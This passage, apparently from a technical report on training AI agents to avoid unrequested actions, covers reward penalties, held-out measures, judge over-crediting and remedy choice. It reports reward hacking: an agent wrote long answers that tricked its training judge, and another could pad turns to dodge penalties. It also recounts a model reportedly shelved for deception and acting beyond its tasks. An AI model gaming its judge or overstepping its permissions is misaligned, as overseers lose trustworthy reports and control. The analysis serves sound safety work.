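BAO sets $w$ to zero and penalises particular habits. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's demonstrations of useful habits, such as revising a hypothesis and planning how to use the remaining turns. During reinforcement learning, a turn loses a fixed amount $\lambda_{\text{ans}}$ if both it and the previous turn involved the user. A second penalty applies when the agent fails after using only $T'$ of its $T$ turns, usually because it spent its token budget on long reasoning. Every turn then loses

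$$\lambda_{\text{think}} \cdot \frac{T - T'}{T'}.$$

An agent that fails after 5 of 15 turns loses $2\lambda_{\text{think}}$ per turn, while one that fails after 12 loses only a quarter of $\lambda_{\text{think}}$ per turn, so the agent has a reason to keep investigating.

The table for models with 4 billion parameters gives the task score, then the share of turns that involved the user. UserRL is an earlier reinforcement learning method for the same puzzles.

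| Puzzle | UserRL | BAO without the penalties | BAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-Gym | 0.53, 38% | 0.72, 38% | 0.69, 21% |
| Telepathy-Gym | 0.66, 43% | 0.56, 53% | 0.66, 19% |
| Turtle-Gym | 0.06, 76% | 0.08, 87% | 0.11, 29% |

BAO matched or improved on UserRL's task score while involving the user much less. On Function-Gym, however, the penalties lowered the share of puzzles solved with the first submitted answer from 33% to 27%. On the other two puzzles, the penalties improved both measures.

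The share of turns that involve the user would also fall if the agent submitted just as many answers but investigated more between them. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an investigation reveals anything, so an agent could avoid it by inserting a useless step between two submissions. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because first-answer success rose on two puzzles and BAO's questions were more varied than UserRL's. Counting submitted answers per puzzle would show whether the agent submitted fewer.

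A retailer could adapt the idea by penalising the assistant for proposing a second refund when the caller has given no new information since the first. This would not penalise a well-timed first refund.

### Keep one measure out of the reward

Once developers add a side measure to the reward, training can exploit errors in how they measure it. A low false trigger rate is then no longer independent evidence that the agent is reliable. The user trial of the GPT-4o update in Section 5 had this weakness.

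Developers can avoid this by measuring false triggers in two ways. An automatic judge can supply the penalty during training, while people label a separate set of calls that no reward uses. The developers run each checkpoint on those calls and stop training, or go back to an earlier checkpoint, if the false-trigger rate passes a limit they set beforehand. If they set the limit after seeing a better timing score, almost any rise in false triggers would look acceptable.

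A limit on false triggers should be paired with a minimum for useful actions, since an agent that never acts has no false triggers. Checking the limit also requires enough data. If 9 of 300 refunds are false, the measured rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.6%, so 300 refunds are too few to confirm that the agent meets a 5% limit.

When developers use a test to choose the best checkpoint, that checkpoint's score tends to overstate its reliability, even if no reward includes the measure. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have an actual false trigger rate of 5%, and each is tested on a different sample of 500 refunds. The lowest measured rate will average about 3.2% by chance alone. The developers need a second set of calls to get a fair estimate for the checkpoint they choose.

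In the Home Loan runs in Section 2, an FTR limit of 0.02 would have ruled out training on the judge alone but allowed a judge's weight of 0.75. PT would have been 15% lower than with the judge alone, but FTR would have been about half as high and the agent would have matched the reference actions much better. A lender that wanted the faster agent would have had to argue for a higher limit before seeing these results.

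### Judges that pass failed work

People can label only a small share of an agent's rollouts, so a language model often labels the rest. When it makes mistakes, it tends to pass failures that sound successful. For example, an agent may politely confirm a booking after the booking system returned an error. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) call this over-crediting. They argue that it matters more than overall agreement with the true outcome, because a wrongly passed agent reaches customers while a wrongly failed one only needs another test.

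One study tested a 7-billion-parameter judge on customer-service tasks where software could check the result. With standard criteria, the judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. A language model then repeatedly rewrote the criteria using attempts with known outcomes, which lowered the rate to 11.5%. The difference was only three attempts, and the improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant. The method is easy to apply because it changes only the judge's instructions, but the evidence that it works is still weak.

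Over-crediting can get worse during training because the agent learns which failures the judge accepts. In Turtle-Gym, a Qwen3 model judged answers during training and GPT-4o judged them during testing. The agent trained with UserRL learned to write long answers that confused the training judge into revealing the solution or awarding points. Yao and colleagues found that this agent's test reward was 15% of its training reward, compared with 57.5% for BAO.

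A release limit fails if the judge's accuracy drops as the agent changes. Suppose the share of refunds that are false rises from 5% to 10%, while the share of those that the judge catches falls from 80% to 40%, so the measured rate stays at 4%. To notice this, people have to check a fresh sample of the trained agent's refunds, including ones that the judge approved. Refunds labeled before training can't reveal it, because they don't contain the new kinds of mistake.

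### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

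GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its tasks without permission, which is a false trigger in the sense used here. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. The case shows that a developer can cancel a planned release because of how a model behaves, even when the model is more capable. It doesn't show that a reward for independence caused the behaviour. A "bar" could also be either a numerical limit or a judgement made after seeing the results.

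Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets some release conditions in advance. It doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. These thresholds concern what a model can do, but the same procedure could apply to how often it acts without being asked (its false trigger rate).

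### Matching the remedy to the cause

These remedies solve different problems, so developers need to find out why false triggers rose before choosing one.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training cases that call for abstention | The agent earns full reward by always acting | Add such cases and reward declining | The agent declines too often |
| Penalty too small | The judge recognises false triggers, but they still become more common | Use a cap with an adjustable penalty | The agent stops doing useful work |
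| Badly set threshold | The agent is still on its old curve of hits against false alarms | Change the threshold after training | More misses |
| Poor discrimination | The agent gets fewer hits at the same false alarm rate | Improve the information or labels, or return to an earlier checkpoint | Extra cost, or the loss of other gains |

The lack of abstention cases in training best explains the results on impossible tool requests and unanswerable questions (see Section 8), so a larger penalty for false triggers would have done little to improve those results. The right number of abstention cases to add depends on the model (see Section 5).

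ProActor's fixed-weight reward is the most likely case of a penalty that was too small, and testing a cap would be a reasonable next step. The timing rubric's judge may not have detected the false triggers, so raising the penalty before improving the judge could suppress correct actions along with wrong ones.

The group-conversation assistants in Section 7 mostly needed a different threshold. A separate rule like PRISM's could make that adjustment in seconds if the assistants' probability estimates were good enough, while retraining them to be cautious would take much more time and compute.

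No threshold can fix poor discrimination. An agent that can't tell a caller who wants a refund from one who wants a repair needs either more information, for instance by asking the caller, or training examples that show the difference. If an earlier checkpoint could tell the two apart, going back to it may be enough. Until one of these works, a person should approve the refunds.
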